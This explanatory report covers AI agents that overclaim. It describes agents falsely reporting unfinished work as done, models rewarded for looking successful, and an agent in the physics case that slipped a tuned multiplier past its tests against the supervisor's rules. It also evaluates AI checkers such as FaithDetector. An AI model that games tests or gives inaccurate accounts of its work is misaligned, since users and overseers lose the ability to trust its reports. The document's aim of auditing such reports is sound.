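The most common explanation is that training rewards the appearance of success. Developers train agents by scoring their attempts at tasks. If the scorer can't see everything the agent did, a confident report of a finished job may score higher than an honest report of a half-finished one, and training will then make confident reports more common. Smyth and colleagues favour this explanation but did not test it.

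Other work offers some support for this. Smyth and colleagues cite experiments in which training on human ratings made models better at convincing the raters without making their answers correspondingly more accurate. They also report that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, made false claims about its actions, which OpenAI blamed on graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI's account is the most direct evidence about a commercial model, because the company could examine its own training, but it is also a company's explanation of its own product. Yang and colleagues describe Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that learned to predict how a computer would respond to an agent's commands. It began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate.

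OpenAI tried to correct o3 by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. In OverclaimBench, the later GPT-5.6 models still made explicit false claims in 48.4% of their incomplete runs. The correction did not solve the problem, but it may have helped, since nobody knows how those models would have behaved without it.

Smyth and colleagues also suggest that the fault could arise even when the scoring is accurate. If every training task is easy enough that the agent always finishes it, the agent always does the work and reports it done, so nothing in the training teaches it that the report depends on the work. The fault would show up only later, when somebody gives the agent a long, dull job. This is plausible, but no experiment has tested it on overclaiming.

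If either account is right, false claims should be more common on harder tasks, where finishing takes more work but claiming to have finished does not. In Advani's AppWorld data, however, agents recorded 88.2% of their failures as successes on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. This is not a clean test, because it counts only failures and the few easy tasks that an agent fails may be unusual, but it is a reason not to treat the explanation as settled.

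A third explanation is that the agent may see no sign of a mistake while it works. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) tested a coding agent on jobs in the business software of an invented company, such as filling two customers' orders within a budget. The agent wrote small programs to do these jobs. In one job, it was allowed to buy only from American suppliers. The software stored each supplier's country, but the agent's program instead looked for words such as "American" and "Northern" in the suppliers' names. The program ran without errors, and the software never flagged the result.

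The agent almost always reported success, whether or not it had succeeded. Ivanov and colleagues suggest this is because it got plenty of feedback about its code and almost none about the customer's goal. For example, a misspelled field name produced an error message at once, but a purchase that broke company policy produced no feedback. An agent trained mostly on programming tasks may therefore have learned to treat a task as finished once the program runs.

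This explanation fits many of the cases Yang and colleagues collected, in which the tests passed but what the user wanted had not happened. But Ivanov and colleagues ran only 20 scenarios with two models and offered the explanation after seeing the results. A proper test would give some agents an error message for breaking company policy and see whether they made fewer false claims than the others.

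Tang and colleagues similarly suggest that training may reward working code but do little to reward honest reports. They offer this as one possible explanation for why faulty code made up a falling share of developers' complaints while misreporting made up a rising share. The doubts about the rise in misreporting apply to this explanation too.

In OverclaimBench, the more capable models in the Claude and GPT families were about as likely as the others to mislead when a review was incomplete. Longer reasoning did not reliably help either. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, had the highest rate of false claims in Advani's customer-service data, claiming success in 79% of its failures. In its written reasoning, it tended to conclude that the action must have worked when it could have checked.

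### How to audit a report

Whatever the cause, the user's remedy is to compare the report with the records. Yang and colleagues propose questions for doing this, and their cases show where people are likely to make mistakes.

The first step is to split the report into separate claims, because a mostly true report can contain a false one. Short words need the most attention. "Done" means that everything the user asked for has happened, so the reviewer has to reread the original request and list what it included.

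Next, the reviewer finds the record behind each claim. For a changed file, this is the change itself, and for a test, it is the full output, since an agent's excerpt may leave out the errors, as it did in the report of "All clean." If the agent claims to have read files, as in a document review, she searches the log for text from each one, because a list of file names shows only that the agent knew the files existed.

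Then she checks that the record concerns the same object, version and conditions as the claim. A user once asked for an error message to appear on a particular card on the screen. The agent instead edited a list on the settings page, which looked similar in the code, and reported that the card would now show the message. A reviewer who checked only that the agent had edited something would have passed it. Versions usually have identifying codes, so she can use these to check that the version that passed the health check is the one that contains the fix. She also asks which conditions the test left out. The plugin that started in 19 milliseconds, for example, had never run inside the real program.

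A case from Yang and colleagues shows how these steps fit together. A user wanted an agent to update a pull request so that it no longer conflicted with the rest of the project. The pull request tracked a branch, or working copy of the code, in a contributor's own copy of the project. The agent combined the changes, ran some tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done."

| Claim | Record | What the record is about | Verdict |
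|---|---|---|---|
| The agent combined the changes | The combined version in the project's history | The changes the user asked for | Supported |
| The tests passed | 225 passing tests | One part of the program | Supported for that part |
| The agent uploaded the result | Output of the upload command | A new branch in the main project | True, but the wrong place |
| "Done" | The pull request's own page | Still shows conflicts | False |

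The first three claims were true, so a reviewer who checked only those would have accepted the report. Only the pull request page showed whether the agent had done what the user asked, and opening it takes a few seconds. The user opened it, and the agent eventually uploaded the same work to the right place.

To check an agent's explanation of what caused a problem, the reviewer looks in the log for evidence that rules out other possible causes. A repair that works is weak evidence for that explanation if it changed several things at once.

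After the report has been checked, some claims will have support, some will be false, and some will have no record either way. A claim with no record may still be true, but someone has to check it before relying on it. For a software repair, that usually means running the program under the conditions in which it used to fail. Tests of the code itself can show much more than the agent's log.

Rewriting an overstated claim to match the evidence also helps. For the plugin, Yang and colleagues suggest saying that it started by itself with a stand-in and that nobody has yet tried it in the real program. This version keeps what the agent achieved. Rejecting the whole report would also have been a mistake, like rejecting an agent's six good repairs because the seventh was missing.

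A single report may contain a dozen claims, and nobody can check them all this way. Yang and colleagues recommend concentrating on the claims that decide whether somebody merges, deploys or builds on the work, and making the checks routine. A wrong report can look fine, and a mistake the first reader misses can last a long time.

### Using AI to check the report

Because the audit is tedious, people may want to give it to another AI system. Yang and colleagues built one, FaithDetector, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It picks out the claims in the report, compares each one with the log of the work that led up to it, and explains its verdict. The four categories guide what it checks. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

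They ran both methods on the randomly sampled reports, which gave them 2,356 claims that they had already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. FaithDetector scored 93.06% on a measure called macro-F1, and the single question scored 80.42%. The percentages they published correspond to these counts:

| | FaithDetector | Single question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
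| Faithful claims flagged by mistake, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |

Macro-F1 is built from two simpler measures. Precision is the share of flagged claims that deserved it. FaithDetector flagged 463 claims and was right about 421, so its precision was 90.9%. Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that it caught, which was 421 out of 484, or 87.0%. F1 combines the two, and is high only if both are high:

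F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 88.9% for unfaithful claims. The same calculation for faithful claims, treating "not flagged" as the verdict, gives 97.2%. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two.

The average matters because about 79% of the claims were faithful. A detector that never flagged anything would have been right that often without catching any unfaithful claims, but its macro-F1 would have been only about 44%.

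Recall is probably the most useful of these numbers for deciding whether to trust a report. The single question missed 195 of the 484 unfaithful claims, or about two in five, so an answer of "no problems found" was weak evidence that a report was accurate. FaithDetector missed 63, or about one in eight. One agent reported building a list that loads more entries as the user scrolls, but the list actually had a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught this false claim, which the single question had missed.

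FaithDetector also makes the opposite mistake of flagging well-supported claims. One agent reported that installing some software packages had created a file called package-lock.json. The log showed that the file did not exist beforehand and that the installation had succeeded. That installation normally creates the file, so the researchers accepted the claim. FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had not checked afterwards that the file was there. A careful human reviewer could make the same objection, but if she insisted on separate confirmation of everything, she would reject a lot of good work.

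The same team designed FaithDetector, labelled the claims and judged which alarms matched which claims, and they acknowledge that their labels could share errors with the detector. The gain of about 13 percentage points over the single question also can't be credited to the four categories alone, because the two methods differed in other ways.

Advani's results are much less encouraging about using AI as a checker. He asked five language models to read customer-service conversations and judge whether the agent had completed the task. He scored them with AUROC, here the chance that a model gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen false success than to a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. No model scored above 0.65, even with the full specification of what the agent should have done. The models tended to accept a confident closing message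 as evidence that the work was done.

A much simpler program, which learned from labelled examples which words and phrases go with false claims, scored about 0.83. If a company's staff could review one conversation in ten, this program would have sent them 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best language model. But half of the program's alarms were false, and it did worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. It also learned the phrasing of current agents, so it could fail if that phrasing changed.

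The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Advani used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked them for one verdict on a whole conversation. Yang and colleagues used a much newer model that could search the log, and asked it about particular claims. Nobody has separated the effect of using a newer model from that of asking about particular claims. Until somebody does, it is safer to have an AI checker point to the record behind each verdict, and to open that record before relying on any important claim.

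## Testing whether a software repair works

Even if an agent's log shows that it edited the right file and that every test passed, the fault may still be there. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Nobody can test every input, so a code change, or patch, can pass every test and still give wrong answers on other inputs. Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests, whether or not it removes the fault. A correct patch removes the fault and preserves the behaviour people wanted.

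*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) describes a beginners' programming class in which students had to write a function that returns the median, or middle value, of three numbers. One student's version worked unless the first number was the largest and the second was the smallest, in which case it finished without returning an answer. The researchers gave the function and six tests to GenProg, an automated repair tool, which produced a patch that passed all six.

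The patch made the function return the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. That is right for 2, 0 and 1, and in the other five tests the second number was never smaller than the first. Other inputs show what the patch did:

| Numbers | Median | Answer before the patch | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 (one of the six tests) | 1 | None | 1 |
| 8, 2, 6 | 6 | None | 6 |
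| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

GenProg chooses its changes partly at random, and another run with the same six tests produced a patch that returns the right answer for any three numbers. The test results alone gave no reason to prefer this patch to the earlier one.

### What happened with early repair tools

GenProg, a software repair tool older than today's language models, deletes lines of a program or copies in lines from elsewhere in it. It then runs the tests and recombines the more successful versions until one passes every test or time runs out. In 2012 its developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in large, widely used programs.

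In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) downloaded the patches from GenProg and two similar tools, reran the tests, and examined every patch that passed.

| Tool | Patches examined | Passed the tests | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |

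Most of the patches appeared to pass the tests only because the scripts that ran the tests were faulty. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, not the image. For the programming language PHP, the test script was written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a bad patch could crash the script. GenProg counted some of those crashes as passes.

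The five correct GenProg patches fixed only 2 of the 105 faults. Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 only removed functionality. Often only the failing test used the faulty feature, so removing the feature removed the failure without breaking other tests. One patch left a program unable to decompress ordinary files. In libtiff, the patches deleted a badly written safety check, which reopened an old security hole through which a remote attacker could run code on the user's computer.

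Qi and colleagues then built a tool called Kali that could only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 faults and correct ones for 3, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for 2. Evidently, a tool could pass many of these tests with almost no ability to repair programs.

Better tests did not help GenProg find any new correct patches. When the researchers corrected the scripts and added tests that exposed the wrong patches, GenProg produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests for those too, it produced none. They also found that in 36 of the 105 supposed faults, developers had deliberately changed what the program did, so there was nothing to repair.

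Smith and colleagues measured the same problem in a controlled way, using 998 faulty versions of six small student programs. Each program had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's description, and the researchers generated most of the other automatically from a model solution. They gave the repair tools the instructor's tests and kept the other set hidden to judge the patches. Half of the patches that passed all the instructor's tests passed no more than 75% of the hidden ones.

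The tools were riskiest on programs that already passed most tests, where they were more likely to break something than to improve the program. More thorough visible tests led to better patches.

The students made similar mistakes. They could find out how many of the instructor's tests their programs passed, but their final versions often failed some of the hidden tests. Smith and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the students' repairs and the tools'. The instructor's solutions were only 13 to 24 lines long, so the 75% figure may not apply to large programs. However, Qi and colleagues found the same kind of failure in programs that people use every day.

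### Patches from language models

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents, contains 500 problems that people reported in real Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code but not the tests used to judge its patch. A patch succeeds if at least one test that used to fail now passes and a selection of other tests still pass.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) re-examined 877 patches from three agents, all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the problem themselves. When the researchers also ran the projects' other test files, 7.8% of the patches failed.

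The researchers also compared each patch with the developers' own repair. They built a tool called PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write tests that one version will pass and the other will fail. It found such a test for 29.6% of the patches. Two versions can differ without either being wrong, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They couldn't decide about the other 51, because the original report did not specify what the program should do where the two versions differed.

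From these counts, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of the successful patches were wrong. That estimate would rise to about 31% if all the undecided patches, none of which they counted as wrong, were wrong. Either figure could be too low, since some wrong patches may have passed both the developers' tests and PatchDiff's.

Most of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported fault at least partly. Eleven fixed it but broke something that used to work, and six were partial repairs that still failed on some of the inputs in question. Three made unnecessary changes that caused new problems, and two contained plain coding errors.

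One of the 11 concerned SymPy, an algebra program. In one mode, SymPy rejected points with ordinary coordinates and gave the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted." The agent's patch switched off the check in that mode. The message disappeared, as the user had wanted, but the program would now accept points with imaginary coordinates. The developers' fix corrected the check. Both versions passed the benchmark's tests, but a single test with an imaginary coordinate was enough to show the difference between them.

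### A rejected patch may still fix the fault

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench software projects to review 296 patches by five AI models. The maintainers, who look after these projects, did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They said whether they would accept each patch into the project and, if not, gave their main reason.

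The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided the AI models' approval rates by this baseline, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' adjusted approval rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their test scores.

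The maintainers could give three reasons for rejecting a patch. "Core functionality" meant that the patch had bugs or did not solve the problem properly. "Breaks other code" meant that it caused damage elsewhere. "Code quality" covered problems such as wordy code or a failure to follow the project's conventions. A patch rejected for code quality may still have fixed the original fault, so the rejections don't show that half of the repairs failed.

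METR charts the reasons each model's patches failed or were rejected, but doesn't give exact percentages. It reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more passing patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also had more rejected over core functionality. On many problems where earlier patches had failed the tests, Claude 4 Opus produced patches whose only fault was poor code quality. Simon Ritter, a software executive quoted in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), read the chart as showing that maintainers seldom rejected a patch for breaking other code.

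The share of passing patches that left the fault in place is therefore probably well below half. But some of the other rejections were over more than trivial details. METR also counted the patches that maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, and by this measure the models' scores were again about half their test scores. About 85% of the human patches met this standard.

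The maintainers could not run the projects' automated checks, so they may have missed some faults. The agents had one attempt and could not respond to comments as a human developer normally would. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and later models could do better.

Reviewers can avoid this confusion by recording separately whether an AI's repair works and whether the code is good enough to keep. An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), scored core functionality separately from quality problems such as missing tests, poor documentation and bad formatting. If a patch removes the fault but needs tidying, the AI has still solved the problem it was given.

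### Tests can also fail a correct repair

A correct patch can also fail a test. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that could reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, in *SWE-bench Verified*, now rates the benchmark "Flawed."

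OpenAI chose those problems because models did badly on them, and such problems are the most likely to have faulty tests, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500, not counting any with faulty tests that OpenAI did not audit. METR found faulty tests much less often. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, across 27 problems, and found valid patches for only one problem. But METR had not chosen those patches at random, and there were too few to establish how common faulty tests are.

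A second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, offers an explanation. Developers write the tests in a pull request to check their own change, so the tests can be too strict for other solutions to the same problem. Suppose the task is to make a program reject negative prices. If the developer's test requires the message "Price must be positive", a patch that rejects negative prices with "Invalid price" would fail.

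Before blaming the patch, a reviewer should compare the failed test with the original request. If the test checks for something nobody requested, the failure is weak evidence against the repair. The reviewer may have to ask the user what they wanted. In one case that Wang and colleagues could not decide, a plotting program crashed when it tried to save a figure. With the agent's patch, the program could save the figure, but a reloaded figure no longer had its canvas, the object that draws it. The developers' version kept the canvas available. The bug report had not mentioned the canvas, so the agent's patch could have been a complete repair or only a partial one.

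### A procedure for testing a repair

Suppose a website lists concerts by day and runs on a computer in Berlin. A Lisbon concert that starts at 23:30 on Friday appears under Saturday, because the program converts the start time to Berlin time, 00:30 on Saturday, before choosing the day. An AI agent proposes a patch. A developer can test it in seven steps, each of which catches a different mistake.

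1. Reproduce the fault without the patch. She loads the Lisbon concert and sees it under Saturday. If she can't make the fault appear, it may already have gone, and its absence after the patch will tell her nothing.

2. Write a test that fails because of the fault. Her test requires the site to list that concert under Friday. Running it now catches a test that would have passed anyway, and reading the failure message catches one that fails for an irrelevant reason, such as a misspelled file name. The test has to check for the right answer. If it checked only that the page loads, it would be as weak as the libtiff scripts.

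3. Apply the patch, change nothing else, and see the test pass. This catches a patch that has no effect, and also one that never reached the version she is running.

4. Remove the patch and see the test fail again. If the test still passes, something else made the fault disappear, perhaps a restart or an updated library. The router's owner could have caught her mistake this way, by switching back to the old channel and finding that the connection still worked.

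5. Put the patch back and run tests that the agent never saw. These should include all the project's existing tests and some new ones, preferably by someone who has read the description of the problem but not the patch. This step catches patches that work only on the known examples and patches that break something else. She should also check that the agent did not alter any of the old tests.

6. Try the repaired program in its real environment, with real data. This catches faults that an artificial set-up hides, as with the plugin that started beside a stand-in and hung in the real program. Qi and colleagues describe patches that passed only because the computer's memory happened to hold convenient values, which might not be there on another machine.

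7. Watch for the fault to return. This catches partial repairs and faults that need rare conditions. She should decide in advance how long to watch, because otherwise she may stop at the first encouraging stretch.

Steps 1 to 4 form a small controlled experiment. They compare the same program with and without the patch, so they can show that the patch causes the change in the test result, but not that the patch is correct. Suppose the agent's patch subtracts an hour from every time. The Lisbon concert moves to Friday, as it should, and goes back to Saturday when the developer removes the patch. But a concert in Berlin at 00:30 on Saturday, which the site used to list correctly, now appears under Friday. The patch passes the first four steps and fails the fifth, as GenProg's bad median patch would have.

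Sometimes a step is impossible or unsafe. If a patch has reorganised a customer database, removing the patch could destroy data, so the developer should do the comparison on a copy. If a fault happened once and nobody can reproduce it, she can still review the reasoning behind the patch but should record the repair as unconfirmed.

### How many clean runs are enough?

A fault that appears only some of the time makes steps 3 and 4 harder, because a single pass could be luck. Suppose the fault appears in a fraction p of runs. If the patch did nothing, the chance that one run is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n runs in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual standard of 95% confidence requires that chance to be no more than 5%:

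(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives the number of clean runs:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If a fault appears in 10% of runs, the developer needs 29 clean runs to bring the chance that an unrepaired fault would go unseen below 5%. The calculation is ln(0.05) / ln(0.90) ≈ 28.4, rounded up.

| How often the fault used to appear | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 run in 2 (p = 0.50) | 5 |
| 3 runs in 10 (p = 0.30) | 9 |
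| 1 run in 10 (p = 0.10) | 29 |
| 1 run in 50 (p = 0.02) | 149 |
| 1 run in 100 (p = 0.01) | 299 |

For rare faults, 3 divided by p is close enough. If a run in the series fails, the developer has to find out whether the same fault caused the failure. If it did, the patch has not removed the fault.

The result means that a useless patch would produce 29 clean runs in a row at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the patch has a 95% chance of working, because that chance also depends on how often such patches work. Suppose half of an agent's patches for faults like this one remove the fault completely and the rest do nothing. After 29 clean runs, the chance that this patch works is about 95%. If only one patch in ten works, the chance is about 70%.

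A series of clean runs can also make a partial improvement look like a complete fix. If a patch reduced the failure rate from 10% to 2%, there would still be a 56% chance of 29 clean runs in a row, even though users would see the fault again.

The value of p is usually an estimate. A developer who saw 3 failures in 30 runs would calculate a rate of 10%, but with so few failures the true rate could plausibly be as low as 2%, and she would then need 149 clean runs instead of 29. It's often worth running the faulty version more times before testing the patch, to get a better estimate.

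The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one run doesn't affect the chance of failure in the next. Real faults often break this assumption. If a program fails only when the network is busy, 29 runs on a quiet Sunday morning may be little better than one. If it fails only after several days of continuous use, restarting it before each run will hide the fault.

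The developer can reduce this problem by spreading the runs over different times, machines and loads, and by alternating between the patched version and the unpatched one, which serves as a control. If the unpatched version also stops failing, the conditions have changed, and clean runs with the patch are weak evidence that it works.

A test that fails at random can also make a good patch look bad. To limit this, Wang and colleagues ran each of PatchDiff's tests 20 times on both versions and kept a test only if one version passed every time and the other failed at least once. This removes most unreliable tests but not all, because a test that fails at random in one run out of ten still has a 12% chance of passing 20 times in a row.

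### A physics program with a made-up number

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes in unusual detail a wrong repair that passed its tests. Nguyen, a physicist, supervised Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, while it wrote a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. The work took 57 sessions over 12 working days. The tests checked the new program's results against those of an established program that does the same calculation.

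Nguyen recorded 15 problems during the work. The agent solved 10 without help, by comparing its results with the established program's and tracing the differences. It solved another two sooner because Nguyen noticed that some numbers were the wrong size. The remaining three needed his knowledge of physics.

The agent was stuck longest on six results that account for how galaxies' own motion distorts their apparent positions. These results were off by between 8% and 86%. For 33 sessions the agent adjusted the numbers inside its existing design, and each adjustment improved one result but made another worse. The design could never have worked, because it treated a smoothing effect as equal in all directions when the effect depends on the viewing angle.

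Nguyen first asked the agent, in general terms, to consider whether its design was wrong. The agent defended the design and kept making adjustments. Nguyen then named the physical effect it had left out and proposed a new design, which the agent built in a single session. The errors fell to between 1% and 2%. The agent deserves credit for writing the repair, and it had earlier found the part of the established program that handles the effect, but Nguyen made the diagnosis. A report that "the AI fixed it" would have omitted his contribution. He accepts that a different agent, told to search the established program more aggressively, might have found the answer without his diagnosis.

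Two of the program's nine results still failed their tests by a percent or two. The agent added a multiplier to one of the formulas, tried values between 0 and 1, and found that 0.27 brought all nine results within 1% of the right answers. Every test now passed, and the agent saved the change as a finished repair.

Nguyen asked whether the multiplier stood for something in the theory or had been copied from the established program. The agent confirmed that neither was true; it had picked the number that made the tests pass. Those tests all used the same set of values for the basic properties of the universe, and Nguyen argues that the predictions would have been wrong with any other set. The error arose because one part of the calculation still treated the smoothing as equal in all directions. Correcting that took three lines of code, and all nine results then passed without a tuned number.

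From the start, Nguyen's written rules had prohibited "fudge factors", corrections chosen only to make a test pass. But the agent treated 0.27 as an ordinary adjustable quantity in a formula and did not report it as a violation. Another rule required testing with several sets of physical values, which is a version of the procedure's fifth step. A shared record of what each session had tried also helped him notice when the agent was making no progress.

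This was one project with one supervisor, so the split of 10, 2 and 3 is weak evidence of how often agents need help elsewhere. Nguyen's question about the multiplier applies more easily to other projects. If a patch makes a failing test pass by changing a waiting time from 3 seconds to 3.7, the reviewer can ask why 3.7 is right and expect a better reason than that the test passes.

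## Judging whether an AI helped to cure a patient

A developer who doubts a repair can remove the patch and see whether the fault comes back, but a doctor can't repeat the past month without the treatment. She has to compare the patient with similar patients, or with the same patient at other times. Stories about AI cures rarely include either comparison.

### The dog with the ChatGPT vaccine

In March 2026, news spread around the world that a Sydney man had used ChatGPT to save his dog from cancer. The man, Paul Conyngham, was an AI consultant with no medical background. In 2024, vets had diagnosed his rescue dog, Rosie, with mast cell cancer, a skin cancer common in dogs. Surgery and chemotherapy helped at first, but the cancer kept returning, and the vets gave her months to live.

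ChatGPT suggested immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack a tumour, and directed Conyngham to a genomics centre at the University of New South Wales, according to Ma (2026) in *An Australian tech entrepreneur used AI to help create the first-ever bespoke*. He paid the centre $3,000 to read the DNA of Rosie's healthy cells and her tumour. He then used AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, to look for mutated proteins that a treatment could target.

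The result was a vaccine for Rosie alone. It used mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making proteins, to teach her immune system to recognise the tumour's mutations. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Science VP Kevin Weil hype AI-assisted dog cancer* (2026) reports Conyngham's claim that Grok, xAI's chatbot, produced the final design. Pall Thordarson, the director of UNSW's RNA Institute, used Conyngham's data to develop the vaccine in less than two months. Reason's *Man Successfully Designs mRNA Vaccine To Treat His Dog's Cancer* (2026) reports that Conyngham then failed to get permission for the UNSW researchers to inject it. Rachel Allavena, a University of Queensland professor with experience of the approval process, got the treatment approved, and Rosie had her first injection in Brisbane.

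| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Vets diagnose the cancer; surgery and chemotherapy fail to stop it |
| November 2024 | Conyngham starts his project |
| December 2025 | Rosie has her first vaccine injection |
| February 2026 | She has a booster |
| March 2026 | Most of her tumours are much smaller, but one large tumour has not responded |
| Later in 2026 | She has another operation, and the cancer returns |
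| July 2026 | Rosie dies |

Accounts differ on how much the tumours shrank. Dawn's *Tech entrepreneur develops AI-designed mRNA vaccine to save dog dying of cancer* reports that one tumour halved, and that Conyngham was planning a second vaccine for the large tumour that had not responded. The Decoder gives Conyngham's own figure of about 75%. Business Recorder's *One man, his dog, and ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he told the news agency AFP the cancer was in partial remission.

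Conyngham was sometimes more careful than many of the people who repeated his story. He told The Australian, "I'm under no illusion that this is a cure," though he believed the treatment had bought Rosie time. But Roberts (2026) quotes a television interview in which he described how he and the scientists had "developed a cure".

### The other drug

While Rosie was getting the vaccine, Conyngham was also giving her a PD-1 inhibitor, an approved type of immunotherapy drug that stops tumours from evading the immune system. Egan Peltan, a chemical biologist and biotech co-founder, argued that this drug was the most likely reason Rosie improved, and that there was no evidence the AI-assisted work had helped.

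Peltan's first point is based on how well such drugs work in general, not on anything observed in Rosie, and some tumours don't respond to them. PYMNTS's *One Dog's Cancer Vaccine Just Became a Real Company* (2026) reports that Conyngham wrote in August that "Chemo and immunotherapy failed" before he designed the vaccine. If he meant that Rosie had spent months on the same PD-1 drug without improving, and that her tumours shrank only once she also had the vaccine, this would be some evidence for the vaccine. If he meant an earlier, different immunotherapy, his post leaves out the main rival explanation.

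The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *mRNA疫苗太慢，狗主人痛失爱犬！全球首个AI定制狗癌疫苗来了* (2026) that microscopy showed large numbers of immune cells attacking the cancer. That makes it more likely that one of the immune treatments was working, but either could have drawn those cells in. A better test would compare Rosie's blood from before and after the injections to see whether she had gained immune cells that recognised the mutations in the vaccine.

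The tumour that didn't respond also can't serve as a control for the ones that did, because the drug and the vaccine both act throughout the body. Conyngham could have learned more by giving the drug alone for a while and adding the vaccine later. But he was trying to save a dying dog, and giving her both at once was reasonable.

Even if the PD-1 drug caused all of the improvement and the vaccine had no effect, an AI might deserve some of the credit, because Conyngham says that a chatbot also pointed him to that drug. How much credit it deserves would depend on whether he or his vet would have found the drug anyway.

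If the vaccine is what helped the dog, many people share the credit with the AI. Bioplatforms Australia's *AI and genomics combine to create personalised cancer vaccine for dog* (2026) notes that the UNSW genomics centre did both the sequencing and the mutation analysis. Conyngham had 17 years' experience in machine learning. Dr Ghaly, a vet, took him seriously when others had not. Conyngham calls Ghaly an unsung hero of the story in a write-up quoted by Inquisitr's *Australian Tech Entrepreneur Claims He Used AI To Cure His Dog's Cancer*.

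Peltan says that people could have done all of this without ChatGPT. The Turkish news site Haberport reports in *Yapay zekayla tasarlanan köpeğe özel mRNA, kanser tedavisinde gündem oldu* that, according to Thordarson, AI sped up the design and helped to reduce manufacturing errors. They could both be right. An expert team may not have needed a chatbot, but Conyngham had no such team until ChatGPT told him where to look. ChatGPT's most useful contribution may have been advising him to sequence the tumour and referring him to the people who could do it.

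### How the story spread

Senior people at AI companies helped spread the story. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, shared it. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, called it "a glimpse of the future". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Conyngham and wrote "This should be a company" in a post that got 1.3 million views. The Decoder points out that neither Weil nor Altman mentioned the lack of evidence that the vaccine had worked.

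Some people also drew conclusions about policy. Reason complained about the ethics paperwork and endorsed a UNSW scientist's question about why humans with cancer weren't getting the same treatment. In April, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a Senate hearing that such treatments would now appear throughout medicine. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet reported his remark in *Yapay zeka ile geliştirilen aşı, köpeğin kanserine çare oldu*, whose headline still called the vaccine a remedy for the dog's cancer.

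In August, Conyngham launched the company. Gamgee (2026) announced $4 million of investment to develop personalised cancer vaccines for dogs, and acknowledged that Rosie's cancer had returned after a later operation. Haberport reports that she was in growing pain as the disease progressed, and that she died in July. Conyngham wrote that he had lost her because he and his colleagues could not make the next vaccine fast enough. His explanation may be true, but it assumes that the first vaccine worked and that a second would have worked too.

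The Verge's *Of course the ChatGPT dog cancer vaccine spawned a startup* found that Gamgee's website advertises a tumour reduction of roughly 75% in its "first documented case". A vet who reads only that figure wouldn't know about the PD-1 drug or the tumour that didn't respond. The Verge also reports that Conyngham credits his intervention with adding years to Rosie's life. She died about seven months after her first injection, so the vaccine can't have added more than that.

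### What one recovery cannot show

Rosie's case has a rival explanation that is easy to identify because somebody recorded the other drug, but often nobody keeps such a record. For example, a man may start taking magnesium for his headaches on a chatbot's advice in the same week that he cuts down on coffee and gets new glasses. If the headaches stop, he will probably credit the magnesium, because that was the change he made to stop them.

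The illness may also have eased by itself, as bad spells often do. This is less likely with cancer, since large tumours seldom shrink without treatment. But a prognosis of "months to live" is a rough estimate, and some patients outlive it whatever treatment they receive. Outliving it is therefore weaker evidence that a treatment worked than a measured change in a tumour.

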